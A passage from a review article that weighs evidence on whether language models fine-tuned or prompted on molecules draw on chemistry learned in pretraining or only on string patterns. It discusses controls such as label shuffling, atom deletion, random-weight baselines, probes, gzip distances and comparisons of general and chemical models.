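Recall is the simplest explanation for a good score, and the team checked for it with the alloys. They searched Google for each composition and tested the fine-tuned model on the roughly 24% without an exact match. Alampara and colleagues plot this test beside the main learning curve and count the ability to generalise beyond the training data among the study's key findings. The search is a sensible but imperfect filter, because an alloy can appear online with its elements in a different order.

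The team also asked ada about the alloys before any fine-tuning. Its answers had a kappa of −0.009, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the model could not answer correctly when asked directly. It may still have contained relevant information, since a small model without fine-tuning often fails by giving the wrong kind of answer.

In another control, the team randomly shuffled the wavelengths among the photoswitches before fine-tuning GPT-3. Its scores fell to about the level of guessing. The team had shuffled the test data as well, so no method could have done better except by luck. A high score would have revealed a fault in the procedure, such as answers leaking into the questions.

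The control supports the claim that GPT-3's normal score depends on a real connection between the strings and the labels in the fine-tuning data, but it does not show that pretraining supplied any chemistry. Shuffling destroys both string patterns and structure-property relationships, so a model that knew no chemistry before fine-tuning would pass the test as easily as one that knew a lot.

Shuffling the labels of the examples while scoring the answers against the true values makes the test much more informative, because any success must then come from somewhere other than the examples. Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 in *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*. They put 60 molecules with their values in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. With correct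 labels, Astra beat the best specialised chemical model on five of six tasks. With shuffled labels, all three models still did unexpectedly well. Ostarkov and colleagues suspected memorised answers in some cases, but noted that a model might also disregard absurd examples and reason from the structure, as a chemist would. Either way, the models used something from training that the shuffled examples could not have taught, which the GPT-3 test could not have detected.

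The test with number codes addresses the question more directly. Jablonka and colleagues replaced each symbol in the photoswitches' SELFIES strings with an arbitrary number. For example, `[C]` became `[1]`. The codes preserve the order and repetition of the symbols but remove their meaning, so nothing GPT-3 had read about carbon or nitrogen could help. Accuracy tended to fall, but the average differences the team plotted are all within about 0.05. The team took the drop as a sign that chemical information in the symbols helps the model, but we could equally stress how much of the performance remained without it.

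Which reading is better depends on what guessing would score, which is unclear. Accuracies in the 2022 plot range from roughly 0.68 to 0.80. If there were two equal classes, guessing would score 0.50, and the model would have kept most of its gain over guessing when given the codes. But the paper's five-class tables use an averaged accuracy that also counts every class the model correctly rejects. Guessing already scores about 0.68 on that scale, so a loss of 0.05 could be a large part of the gain. The team also had only about ten runs per notation, and the codes may have lowered accuracy simply because they were unfamiliar. The test shows that GPT-3 could learn from meaningless symbols, but not how much the chemical symbols helped.

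The team also asked the fine-tuned models nonsense questions. A model fine-tuned on photoswitches gave 0 as the transition wavelength of "Kevin", a cat, a tree, random letters and impossible combinations of elements. A model fine-tuned for inverse design responded to a request for a wavelength of "Kevin" with a valid photoswitch, usually the same one it gave for other nonsense.

A chemist would reject such questions, but the model's answers to them are weak evidence of whether it had learned chemistry. Fine-tuning had rewarded it only for producing a class, never for declining to answer, so an answer from a fine-tuned model doesn't show that the question made sense. A conventional classifier would also return a class for any input it could process.

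Finally, the team repeated the photoswitch task with open models. GPT-J needed more passes through the examples than GPT-3 but was competitive on all but the smallest training sets. The team also tried eight sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Larger models did better, though one with a billion weights already did well. So the result does not depend on OpenAI's model or its undisclosed data. The larger Pythia models may have done better because they retained more chemistry from their training text, which was the same for every size, or because they were better at finding patterns in new examples.

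In public, the team emphasized usefulness more than mechanism. Berend Smit, the senior author, said in a University of Jena press release that the crucial point was that the model is "as easy to use as a literature search". That claim requires only good predictions and a simple interface, and the experiments support it for many tasks. None of these controls establishes the further claim that the predictions draw on collective knowledge from the model's pretraining.

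### A larger dataset of semiconductor molecules

Xie and colleagues were more cautious from the start about how GPT-3 made its predictions. They warned that a good score shows the model has found correlations but doesn't show that they are chemically meaningful, and they designed several experiments to find out what information the model was using.

Their main dataset contained 48,182 organic molecules that might serve as semiconductors. Electrons in a molecule occupy orbitals, each with its own energy. The energies of the highest occupied orbital (HOMO) and the lowest empty one (LUMO) determine how readily the molecule gives up or accepts an electron. Quantum-chemical calculations had supplied both energies for every molecule. The team divided each range of energies into classes, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80% of the molecules and tested it on the rest.

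They used only the SMILES string as the prompt, without a question like the one Jablonka and colleagues included, and the answer was the class number. The examples never mentioned orbitals or energies, so the model could not connect the task with pretraining text that used those terms.

One baseline was Chemprop, a graph neural network, and the other was a conventional classifier that used 20 calculated properties of each molecule. The last row of the table comes from a separate set of 572 molecules that chemists had tested in the laboratory for their ability to produce hydrogen using light.

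| Task | GPT-3 | Graph neural network | Classifier on 20 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOMO, 3 classes | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| HOMO, 4 classes | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| HOMO, 5 classes | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| LUMO, 3 classes | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Hydrogen production, 2 classes | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

GPT-3 was almost as accurate as the graph network with three classes, but its accuracy dropped sharply with four or five, and the gap widened. Xie and colleagues concluded that the method could sort molecules roughly before more computationally demanding calculations but was unlikely to give near-quantitative predictions.

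The drop from 0.92 to 0.68 when a fourth class was added is suspiciously large, and the simple classifier fell even further. One possible reason is that the team divided the energy range into equal intervals rather than dividing the molecules into equal groups, so most molecules could have fallen in the middle of the three classes. Adding a fourth class would then have split that large group. The table does not include a baseline that always picks the most common class, which would have shown how difficult the three-class task was. The same uncertainty applies to the follow-up experiments, which all used three classes.

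### Deleted atoms and withheld families

To see which parts of a molecule affected GPT-3's predictions, Xie and colleagues took the 7,714 test molecules whose HOMO class the model had predicted correctly and replaced one atom at a time with a placeholder for "missing". Doing this for every atom other than carbon and hydrogen produced 45,763 altered strings. The prediction stayed the same for 95.2% of them.

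The team described this as robustness, but the model may simply not have been using the deleted atoms. A chemist who sees a smudged letter in a long formula can often infer the atom from its surroundings and still answer correctly. A model that didn't use oxygen or nitrogen at all would be right just as often, so the agreement rate cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The second is a real possibility because the team never deleted a carbon, and in these molecules the carbon rings do much to set the HOMO energy. A model that used only the pattern of rings could score well and be unaffected by every deletion.

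It is also unclear how often the prediction should have changed. With three broad classes, removing one atom from a large molecule may not change its true class. A string with a missing atom also doesn't describe a real molecule, so it has no correct answer. For a proper comparison, the team would have had to replace each atom with another that gives a real molecule, recalculate the HOMO energy and check whether the model's prediction changed when the energy did.

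The team then deleted whole chemical groups. The HOMO predictions changed in 15% of cases for enamines, 14% for nitro groups and 13% for ketones, but only 3% for imines. Xie and colleagues suggested that the groups that mattered most tend to take part in conjugation, the sharing of electrons across neighbouring bonds, which affects orbital energies. This fits some of the data, but nitro groups and ketones attract electrons strongly, so a chemist would expect removing them to affect the LUMO at least as much as the HOMO. The LUMO predictions changed in only 7% of cases for nitro groups and 4% for ketones. Broad classes may again explain why so few predictions changed.

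A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the model was not ignoring the altered positions. Xie and colleagues deleted a nitrile group, a carbon and nitrogen joined by a triple bond, from one molecule, and the prediction stayed correct. When they replaced the group with random elements in 100 different versions, the model no longer predicted the original class for 80 of them. The model was therefore reacting to what was in that position, and they suggested that it had been filling in the missing group after the deletion. They saw the same effect in other molecules, but in many cases the prediction stayed the same whatever they inserted, so the model seems to have used such details only for some molecules.

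Another experiment tested whether GPT-3 could handle unfamiliar kinds of molecule. The team removed whole families of molecules, each defined by a shared structural unit, from the training data and tested the model on them. The first five families contained hydrocarbons made of fused rings, such as naphthalene and anthracene. With all five withheld (1,402 molecules), GPT-3 put 97% in the right HOMO class and 93% in the right LUMO class, compared with 98% and 95% for the graph network. Quinones, which have two oxygens attached to a ring, were harder. GPT-3's HOMO accuracy for the three quinone families was between 82% and 86%, compared with 91% for the graph network.

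These results are evidence that GPT-3 did not merely copy the class of a near-identical molecule, but weaker evidence that it learned general chemical rules. The 97% on withheld hydrocarbons is higher than the 92% on ordinary test molecules, so these families were probably easy, perhaps because most of their members share a class. String patterns can also carry over between families, since a fused ring looks much the same in SMILES in any of them. The graph network, which had no pretraining on text, generalised at least as well in nearly every case.

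Xie and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned GPT-3 can detect chemically meaningful patterns but does not understand the principles behind them. They wrote that "in no sense does GPT 'know'" that a ketone is prone to conjugation. Their claim that the model detects meaningful patterns is generous, because a model that ignored details of its input would also have passed many of the deletion tests. Xie and colleagues also found that predictions often changed when they wrote the same molecule as a different SMILES string.

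### Why the teams disagree about small datasets

With fewer than 1,000 training examples, GPT-3's accuracy on Xie and colleagues' three-class tasks was below 0.6, and the graph network did better. With about 9,600 examples, GPT-3's accuracy passed 0.9 and nearly matched the graph network's. This looks like the opposite of what Jablonka and colleagues reported. Model size cannot explain the difference, because both teams used ada.

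The tasks were very different, however. Most photoswitches share the same nitrogen pair between two rings, so ten or fifty examples cover a fair part of the variety. The semiconductor molecules come from a general database of crystal structures, and 1,000 of them are only 2% of a much more diverse set. A graph network receives the atoms and bonds directly, but GPT-3 has to learn from the examples which parts of a string matter, and it has more to learn when the molecules are more varied.

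The input format also differed. Jablonka and colleagues got their best photoswitch result with ten examples by using IUPAC names, while Xie and colleagues used SMILES. GPT-3 did not outperform the Gaussian process on SMILES in the 2022 paper either, so the two groups' results disagree less when we compare only those based on SMILES. Jablonka and colleagues' questions also named the property, which might have helped a model whose training text discussed it.

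Some of the first team's baselines were weak on tiny datasets. The graph network that GPT-3 beat with 50 photoswitches did worse than guessing the same value every time. On polymers, with ten examples, GPT-3 had an error of 3.1, against 12.3 for a method based on decision trees. The trees' error was the same to two decimals in every run, which suggests that they gave the same answer whatever the examples were. Learning anything from ten examples is useful, but beating a method that has not begun to learn does not show that GPT-3 knows chemistry.

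Training settings may also have contributed. Jablonka and colleagues found that too few passes through a small dataset could leave GPT-3 performing worse than chance. If Xie and colleagues used the same number of passes for 500 molecules as for 38,000, training on the 500 would have adjusted the model far less.

Xie and colleagues' results on their second dataset support the view that the task matters more than the number of examples. With only about 515 training molecules, GPT-3 predicted hydrogen production slightly better than the graph network (0.88 against 0.86). That task had two classes and a narrower range of molecules, much like the tasks on which Jablonka and colleagues had succeeded. The two studies suggest that GPT-3 needs few examples when the molecules are alike and the classes are broad, but many when the molecules are diverse.

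### Open models on laboratory data

Jablonka and Smit's next study, *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models for real-world chemistry and material science* (Van Herck, Gil and colleagues, 2024), tested the method on data that nobody had prepared for machine learning. The team collected 22 case studies from researchers in different fields, on subjects from the melting points of fats to desalination plants. They fine-tuned three open general-purpose models, GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each with 6 to 8 billion weights. The basic task was to predict whether a value was in the upper or lower half of the data, so guessing scored 50%.

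The models beat guessing in nearly every case. In more than 80% of the case studies, the best language model also outperformed random forests and XGBoost, two common methods that combine many decision trees. That count somewhat favours the language models, because it compares the best of three language models with the best of two conventional ones, and many of the margins were small. The study also did not run a Gaussian process or a graph network on every case study, and a graph network had been the strongest baseline against GPT-3 in Xie and colleagues' tests.

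Two case studies show that the models learned to make predictions they could not make beforehand. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, correctly classified compounds as having high or low melting points 50% of the time, while a fine-tuned GPT-J reached 69%. For viscosity, ChatGPT scored 55%, and GPT-J scored 80% after training on 80 examples. ChatGPT was a different model, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but they make direct recall of published values an unlikely explanation for GPT-J's accuracy.

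Fine-tuning worked poorly on very small datasets. With 16 measurements of a reaction's yield, no setting produced a useful model. With 20 examples of whether a synthesis had worked, ten passes through the data were not enough for the models to learn to answer with a 0 or a 1. Fifty passes raised the average accuracy to 89%, but the dataset had only 25 entries, so each test could include at most five. Alampara and colleagues, in a review of studies of this kind, note that with 15 training examples all the fine-tuned models scored below a random baseline.

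The choice of notation had no consistent effect. For the speed of polymerisation, GPT-J scored 76% with SMILES and 57% with IUPAC names, whereas GPT-3 did better with names on photoswitches. The polymerisation dataset had only 23 entries, so its difference could be due to chance. For the fats, four notations gave similar results. These results do not support a general rule that names bring out more chemical knowledge.

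Two other case studies give more direct evidence about what the models learn. In the first, the task was to predict how strongly a polymer chain of 20 units, each called A or B, sticks to a surface. The polymer was hypothetical and the letters arbitrary, so the model could not have learned what an A does from its pretraining text. Llama still reached 96%, compared with 94% for XGBoost and 90% for a random forest.

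In the second, the models had to recognise proteins that tend to separate into droplets inside cells. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which chemists write as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. GPT-J scored 95% on the normal sequences. The team then scrambled each protein's letters, which kept the number of each amino acid but destroyed their order. A model trained on the scrambled sequences still scored 86%, so most of the success needed only a count of each letter. The count is chemically relevant because some amino acids promote droplets, but using it takes no knowledge of how a protein is built.

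Van Herck and colleagues wrote that a language model draws on knowledge from internet text, but that with the A and B chains it acts as a flexible "n-gram-like" model, which works from short runs of characters. They also suspected that pretraining helps where the notation is common online, because the models did better against conventional methods on SMILES strings than on the settings of industrial equipment. The A and B chains count against that explanation, since the language models beat the conventional methods there too, though the notation carried no chemical meaning. None of the case studies tested the explanation by including an identical network without pretraining.

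## Comparing general pretraining with the alternatives

To find out what ordinary text contributes, researchers would need to compare three networks of the same design and size. One would start with random weights, one would be pretrained on ordinary text, and one would be pretrained on molecule strings. All three would then train on the same few hundred molecules and be tested on the same unseen ones. If the random-weight network did as well as the text-pretrained one, the examples alone would explain the result. If the text-pretrained network did better, pretraining would have helped, but not necessarily by teaching it chemistry. Practice at predicting any kind of text might make a network quicker to learn from examples. The third network would show how ordinary text compares with molecule strings, the obvious alternative for pretraining.

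The published experiments each cover part of this design.

### Random weights, gibberish and computer code

In *LIFT*, Dinh, Zeng and colleagues (2022) came closest to the full comparison, though they used no molecules. They turned the rows of ordinary data tables into sentences and fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, to finish each sentence with the right class. They repeated this with a copy of GPT-J with random weights, a copy trained further on gibberish, and CodeGen, a model with 2 billion weights pretrained mainly on code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

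| Dataset | Always the most common class | GPT-J | GPT-J, random weights | GPT-J after gibberish | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 25 | 96 | 26 | 96 | 94 |
| Two circles | 50 | 76 | 50 | 69 | 53 |
| Iris flowers | 33 | 97 | 28 | 94 | 43 |
| Customers | 68 | 85 | 52 | 67 | 46 |
| Wines | 39 | 94 | 22 | 84 | 78 |
| LED digits | 11 | 65 | 12 | 73 | 11 |

The blobs row is the most instructive. The blobs are four artificial clusters of points, and GPT-J could not have learned their locations from its training text. Pretraining still raised its accuracy from 26% to 96%. In the other tables, the columns were called x1, x2 and so on, so the model could not connect them with text about flowers or wine. A pretrained model could therefore beat an untrained copy by a wide margin on molecules without having learned any chemistry from its text.

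The untrained copy was also a weak baseline. On three of the tables, it did clearly worse than a program that always picks the most common class. Dinh and colleagues counted any answer that was not a valid class as wrong, and the copy had probably not learned to write a sensible answer. A small network that outputs a class directly, as a graph neural network does, would be a fairer test of what can be learned from the examples alone.

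Dinh and colleagues concluded that the method needs pretraining on natural language, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that it needs pretraining at all. CodeGen was a third of GPT-J's size, which may explain its lower scores better than its training on code does. The model trained on gibberish was a copy of GPT-J that had already had ordinary pretraining.

Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much subject knowledge helps. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on four tables with the real column names, with no names, and with the names shuffled. On a table of vehicle outlines, accuracy was 75% with the real names, 70% or 72% with no names, depending on the wording, and 69% or 70% with shuffled names. On a table about contraceptive choice, the real names did not help. Knowing what the columns meant added a few points at best, whereas pretraining itself added tens of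 points. The proportions could be different for molecules, but these results are a reason not to assume that pretraining helps mostly by supplying knowledge.

### Choosing the next molecule to test

Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, compared general and chemical pretraining. Their task was Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching a large library of molecules when each test is expensive. A statistical model predicts a value for each untested molecule and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The search uses both to choose which molecule to test next, adds the result to the data and repeats. A better representation of the molecules should help the search find a good molecule sooner.

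The team used six libraries of between 392 and 10,449 molecules, including photoswitches, battery materials and possible drugs. Simulations had already supplied a value for every molecule, so the team could look up the result of each "test". They represented the molecules by embeddings from three general-purpose models (T5, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2) and two models trained on chemistry (T5-Chem and MolFormer). They used fingerprints as the conventional baseline.

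The general models' embeddings tended to do worse than fingerprints, and the chemical models' embeddings were generally the best. T5-Chem outperformed Llama 2 with 220 million weights, about a thirtieth as many. MolFormer, with only 44 million, did slightly better than T5-Chem on average. It had trained on 100 million molecules, compared with T5-Chem's 33 million, and Kristiadi and colleagues suggested that chemical data may matter more here than skill with language.

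The comparison between T5 and T5-Chem is closest to the ideal experiment because the two models share a design. The match is imperfect, since T5-Chem learned from text about molecules as well as from molecular strings. The study also didn't include a network with random weights, so it can't show whether pretraining made T5's embeddings any more useful for chemistry.

The team then fine-tuned the networks with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. This improved both T5 and T5-Chem on most of the problems, although T5-Chem got worse on solar-cell materials. Kristiadi and colleagues concluded that language models help, "but only if they have been pretrained or finetuned with domain-specific data."

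T5's embeddings were less useful than a list of substructures before fine-tuning and more useful after it, so good performance from a fine-tuned general model, such as GPT-3, does not imply that the model had learned the chemistry beforehand. But the models were small and are now old. GPT-4, given examples in the prompt and tested on a reduced library of 200 molecules, did much better than Llama 2 but still worse than T5-Chem's embeddings.

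### Classifiers on frozen embeddings

A simpler test omits the search and fits a linear formula that predicts a property from each molecule's embedding. The model's weights stay frozen, so any information the formula uses must come from the pretrained network or from the molecule's string itself, not from fine-tuning.

Sadeghi, Bui and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models understand molecules?*, ran this test on MoleculeNet data. The BBBP dataset records whether a compound passes from the blood into the brain, BACE whether it blocks the BACE enzyme, and HIV whether it acts against the virus. For these three, the table gives AUROC, the ranking score that Jablonka and colleagues used for Tox21; guessing gives 0.5. For solubility and lipophilicity (how much more readily a compound dissolves in fat than in water), it gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions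 no better than using the mean every time.

| Input to the formula | BBBP | BACE | HIV | Solubility, R² | Lipophilicity, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 0.896 | 0.880 | 0.797 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| ChemBERTa (chemical) | 0.944 | 0.862 | 0.767 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| MolFormer-XL (chemical) | 0.934 | 0.860 | 0.804 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| BERT (general) | 0.947 | 0.845 | 0.780 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI embedding (general) | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.746 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
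| LLaMA (general) | 0.953 | 0.859 | 0.802 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 (general) | 0.945 | 0.863 | 0.799 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

Sadeghi and colleagues call the OpenAI model "GPT", but it is a separate text-embedding product, so its scores are weak evidence about GPT-3. The OpenAI model beat fingerprints on BBBP but did much worse than them on BACE. LLaMA did better than the OpenAI model on every dataset and roughly matched the two chemical models on the classification tasks.

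BERT's results cast doubt on that apparent support for general pretraining. BERT is a small Google model from 2018 that learned from books and Wikipedia, so it cannot have seen many SMILES strings. Yet it matched ChemBERTa on BBBP and nearly matched it on solubility. Either BERT learned a surprising amount of chemistry from encyclopedia articles, or these tasks require very little chemistry knowledge.

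The second explanation is easier to believe. An embedding retains much of the information about which tokens a string contains and how long the string is, even if the network doesn't use it, so a linear formula can exploit string patterns. For example, the `O` and `N` counts that suggest a molecule is soluble also suggest that it will stay out of the brain. Fingerprints may do badly on solubility because a fingerprint that records only whether a substructure is present leaves out how often it occurs, and therefore much of the information about the molecule's size. Fingerprints did better on BACE, where many of the molecules are variations on a few designs and exact fragments matter more than overall composition.

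The study does not report fitting the same formula to character counts or to embeddings from a network with random weights. It would have needed one of these comparisons to rule out string patterns as the explanation.

Sadeghi and colleagues also predicted which pairs of drugs interact, and here the general models led by a wide margin. On one of the two collections, Llama 2's embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.871 for fingerprints and 0.527 for ChemBERTa. But the team had divided the interactions, not the drugs, between training and testing, so the same drugs appeared in both. A method could therefore do well by identifying each drug and learning how often it interacts. Longer embeddings make drugs easier to tell apart, and the scores closely followed length. Llama 2's embeddings have about 4,100 numbers, BERT's 768 and ChemBERTa's 384. The researchers also noticed this link,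 and length is a simpler explanation for the results than a better grasp of pharmacology.

### Prediction by file compression

*Parameter-Free Molecular Classification and Regression with Gzip* (2023) tested how far a method can get with no pretraining and no chemistry, using gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Weinreich and Probst (2024) developed the idea further in *Learning on compressed molecular representations*.

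Gzip saves space by replacing a repeated run of characters with a reference to its earlier occurrence. If two strings share long runs, compressing them together takes hardly more room than compressing one alone. Writing *C*(*x*) for the compressed length of string *x*, and *xy* for the two strings joined, the distance between them is

(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

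The method predicts a property of a new molecule by combining the values of the known molecules at the smallest distance from it. It has no weights to train and no built-in knowledge of chemistry, such as that `O` stands for oxygen, so the same procedure could be applied to any text.

Weinreich and Probst report that the approach is generally competitive with methods based on fingerprints and graph neural networks. Some versions also included calculated chemical properties written as text, so not every result comes from the bare strings alone. Even so, their results are a useful baseline, because a language model that does about as well as gzip on a dataset has given no sign of using chemistry there.

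The method can miss large chemical differences between molecules whose strings are similar. The strings for toluene (`Cc1ccccc1`) and phenol (`Oc1ccccc1`) differ only in their first character, so a compressor treats them as nearly identical, yet phenol is more than a hundred times as soluble in water. A dataset with many such pairs would distinguish knowledge of chemistry from string matching much better than a random sample does.

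### Looking inside the layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces its own embedding of the input. A probe is a simple formula that predicts some fact from one layer's embedding, such as whether a molecule in the input contains a ring. Probes can therefore test directly whether the model extracts a molecule's structure from the text.

Probe results are also easy to misread, because a flexible probe can learn the task itself rather than reveal what the model has learned. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) describes an example from models that work on the positions of atoms. The researchers subtracted whatever a molecule's composition could explain from a model's embeddings, but a probe made of decision trees still reconstructed the composition. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which the probe has to learn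 arbitrary labels. If it learns those well too, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Researchers can also run the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

In *Probing Chemical Language Models*, Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026) probed eight models pretrained on SMILES, and untrained versions with random weights, for 78 substructures. The untrained networks already identified rings well in their first layer, because a probe only has to detect the lower-case letters of aromatic atoms. Pretraining added little for rings, and it made the probes less accurate for a few of them, such as furan and thiophene.

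Pretraining did help with functional groups that depend on context. Probes for carboxylic acids, phenols, amides and ketones improved in every model. Acetic acid is `CC(=O)O` and its methyl ester is `CC(=O)OC`, so a network can tell the acid from the ester only by what follows the last oxygen. The comparison with untrained networks makes it credible that pretrained models read structure to this modest extent.

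Karnysheva and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to predict solubility and lipophilicity. The substructures whose representation changed most tended to be ones chemists already link to these properties. So fine-tuning can at least adjust the chemically relevant parts of a network. But all eight models had been trained on molecule strings, so the study doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text would contain those parts.

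*Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) reports linear probes of Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. The probes used the model's 24th layer to estimate the weight, lipophilicity and polar surface area of 1,000 molecules written in several notations. SMILES gave some of the best results, as expected for a notation common on the web. But the best came from MolJSON, which did not exist when Qwen3-4B was released. Familiarity with a notation therefore can't fully explain the results. MolJSON's explicit list of atoms and bonds may be easier to process, though CML, which is also explicit but has a different format, did worse.

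These three properties are easy to estimate from atom counts, which determine the weight exactly and the other two roughly, so a good probe score could come from counting alone. Qwen3-4B's written answers about lipophilicity and polar surface area tracked the true values much better than the probes did. The model must work out part of its answer in a form that a linear probe of that layer misses, so a weak probe score doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

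### When general models overtook chemical ones

Kristiadi and colleagues' ranking did not last. Busch and colleagues summarise their 2025 study as showing that GPT-4o and o1, two general-purpose OpenAI models, outperformed chemistry-specialised models at predicting numbers. Ostarkov and colleagues made a much fuller comparison in their 60-example test, giving the same 60 values to eleven chemical models, both frozen and fine-tuned, with a choice of seven prediction methods for the frozen ones. The scores are R², except for BACE, where the researchers rescaled AUROC so that guessing gives 0.

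| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best chemical model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal energy | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Energy of the lowest empty orbital | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Energy of dissolving in water | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Solubility | 0.92 | −4.66 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Blocks BACE | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Some of these gaps are less impressive than they look. A small molecule's internal energy is very nearly a sum of fixed contributions from its atoms, so a method that counts atoms can score close to 1. The −4.66 looks like a fit that went badly wrong on a few molecules, so it is weak evidence of what chemical pretraining is worth. Stronger baselines than the chemical models were also available. Combining 43 standard calculated properties with a network pretrained to fill in tables gave scores of 0.70 for the orbital energy, 0.86 for the energy of dissolving and 0.64 for solubility. Astra beat those scores too,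 but by a smaller margin.

The general model's advantage shrinks as the amount of data grows. With 1,000 known values of the orbital energy, Astra scored 0.93 and the best chemical model scored 0.91. With 10,000 values, a chemical model with a billion weights reached 0.97, but a prompt that long is impractical for Astra. One would expect this pattern if Astra already had relevant information before it saw the examples.

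Ostarkov and colleagues attribute the head start to the breadth of general training. Chemical models are trained mostly on structures, while general models are also trained on text about properties and physical laws. They compare training on structures alone to teaching a language from a list of words without sentences. Sagawa and Kojima (2026) provide some indirect support in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* They pretrained chemical models on between 0.7 and 42.4 billion tokens of SMILES. The models kept getting better at filling in missing parts of a string, but their property predictions typically improved only up to about 2.7 billion tokens. In a separate run, property predictions peaked before the model had gone through its data once. So these models don't seem to be held back by a shortage of structures alone.

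The comparison can't establish this explanation, plausible as it is, because Astra and a chemical model differ in far more than the subject of their pretraining. Astra is presumably many times larger, and its developers also trained it to reason and to do mathematics. It receives the name and units of the property, which a chemical model with a fitted formula does not. It may also have memorised some of the test values. Any of these differences could account for part of the lead. To isolate the effect of general text, someone would have to train a chemical model of the same size with the same later training stages, at enormous cost, or compare small models of both kinds under equal conditions.

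Other comparisons give mixed results. In *CHEMSETS*, a collection of chemistry tests, recent open general-purpose reasoning models also outperform chemistry-specialised language models, which do poorly outside the tasks they trained on. In *MolRGen* (2026), by contrast, most models of both kinds struggled to beat random guessing at predicting numbers, including general-purpose ones such as MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3-Next-80B. Conventional machine learning outperformed all of them. Fine-tuning can also change how general models rank. In *Regression with Large Language Models for Materials and Molecular Property Prediction*, a fine-tuned Llama 3 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, possibly because OpenAI lets users adjust fewer training settings.

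Chemical language models are also a weaker baseline than they may seem. Sultan, Sieg and colleagues (2024) reviewed these models in *Transformers for molecular property prediction* and found that they performed only about as well as older methods. They also found so little agreement on how to split the data that many published scores could not be compared properly. The general models in Busch and colleagues' 2026 tests did not surpass the published results of graph neural networks, even with up to 1,000 examples.

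Another result from Ostarkov and colleagues suggests that the general models' advantage lies in their written answers rather than their embeddings. They took embeddings from Gemini Embedding 2, a general-purpose Google model, and fitted the same prediction methods to them as to the chemical models' embeddings. The scores were low, sometimes close to guessing, and matched the chemical models only on the orbital energy. Gemini 4 Argon, answering in words with the same 60 examples in its prompt, came close to Astra on most tasks. The two Google models are different networks, so the gap between them may have other causes. But Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern, with written answers that were better than anything a linear formula could extract from its layers.

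## Asking models directly about molecules

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity of fine-tuning by asking questions about molecules to a model that has not been trained on the task. Until about 2024, models usually answered poorly when a question required reading a SMILES string exactly. Their answers then improved quickly, as developers trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering.

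### Early tests

In *Assessment of chemistry knowledge in large language models that generate code* (2023), White and colleagues gave code-writing models chemistry problems as programming exercises. The models wrote correct programs on many topics. Some changes to the prompt, such as adding a copyright notice at the top of the file, raised accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points. A copyright notice contains no chemistry, so a low score can reflect the prompt as much as the model's knowledge. A correct program is also weak evidence that the model can read a molecule's structure, because the program can use a chemistry library to do that.

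*What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on eight practical tasks by asking them 100 questions per task, both with and without solved examples in the prompt. GPT-4 ranked first or tied for first on six of the eight tasks. It sometimes beat conventional methods at classifying molecules from MoleculeNet by their properties.

No model exceeded 8% accuracy at converting between SMILES strings, IUPAC names and molecular formulas. When asked for the product of a reaction, GPT-4 scored about 70 percentage points below Chemformer, a model trained on chemistry. Guo and colleagues attributed these failures partly to a poor understanding of SMILES.

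A model could judge whether a molecule was toxic but not name it, possibly because string patterns or remembered values are enough to predict properties. But the property questions were also easier to get right. They had two possible answers, so guesses were often correct, whereas a single wrong character can make a name or a SMILES string wrong.

### Separating recall from structure reading

Many chemistry tests resemble exams. ChemBench, published in 2025 by the group behind ChemPile, has more than 2,600 questions on subjects from organic chemistry to laboratory safety, and about 93% of them are multiple choice. A model that knows what a drug treats may have read it on a medical website without seeing the drug's structure. Even when a question includes a SMILES string, the model may eliminate the wrong options without reading the string. A good score therefore shows that a model knows a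 lot of chemistry, but not whether it can interpret a molecule's structure.

*Same molecule, Different Knowledge* tested seven open models on 896 approved drugs, identifying each drug by its common name in one version of a question and by its SMILES string in another. Qwen2-72B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, correctly gave the drug's medical use 43.5% of the time from the name but only 0.9% of the time from the string. It did better with the string on questions about structure. Its accuracy rose from 71% to 84% on whether the drug contained a benzene ring, and from 40% to 62% on counting nitrogen atoms.

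The researchers then paired the string of one drug with the name of another. Answers about medical use mostly matched the name, while answers about the benzene ring mostly matched the string. The models seem to have recalled facts associated with the name and worked out structural facts from the string.

The clearest tests of whether a model can read a molecule's structure use questions whose answers depend only on its atoms and bonds. A short program can compute these answers for any molecule, so researchers can keep generating questions that no model has seen.

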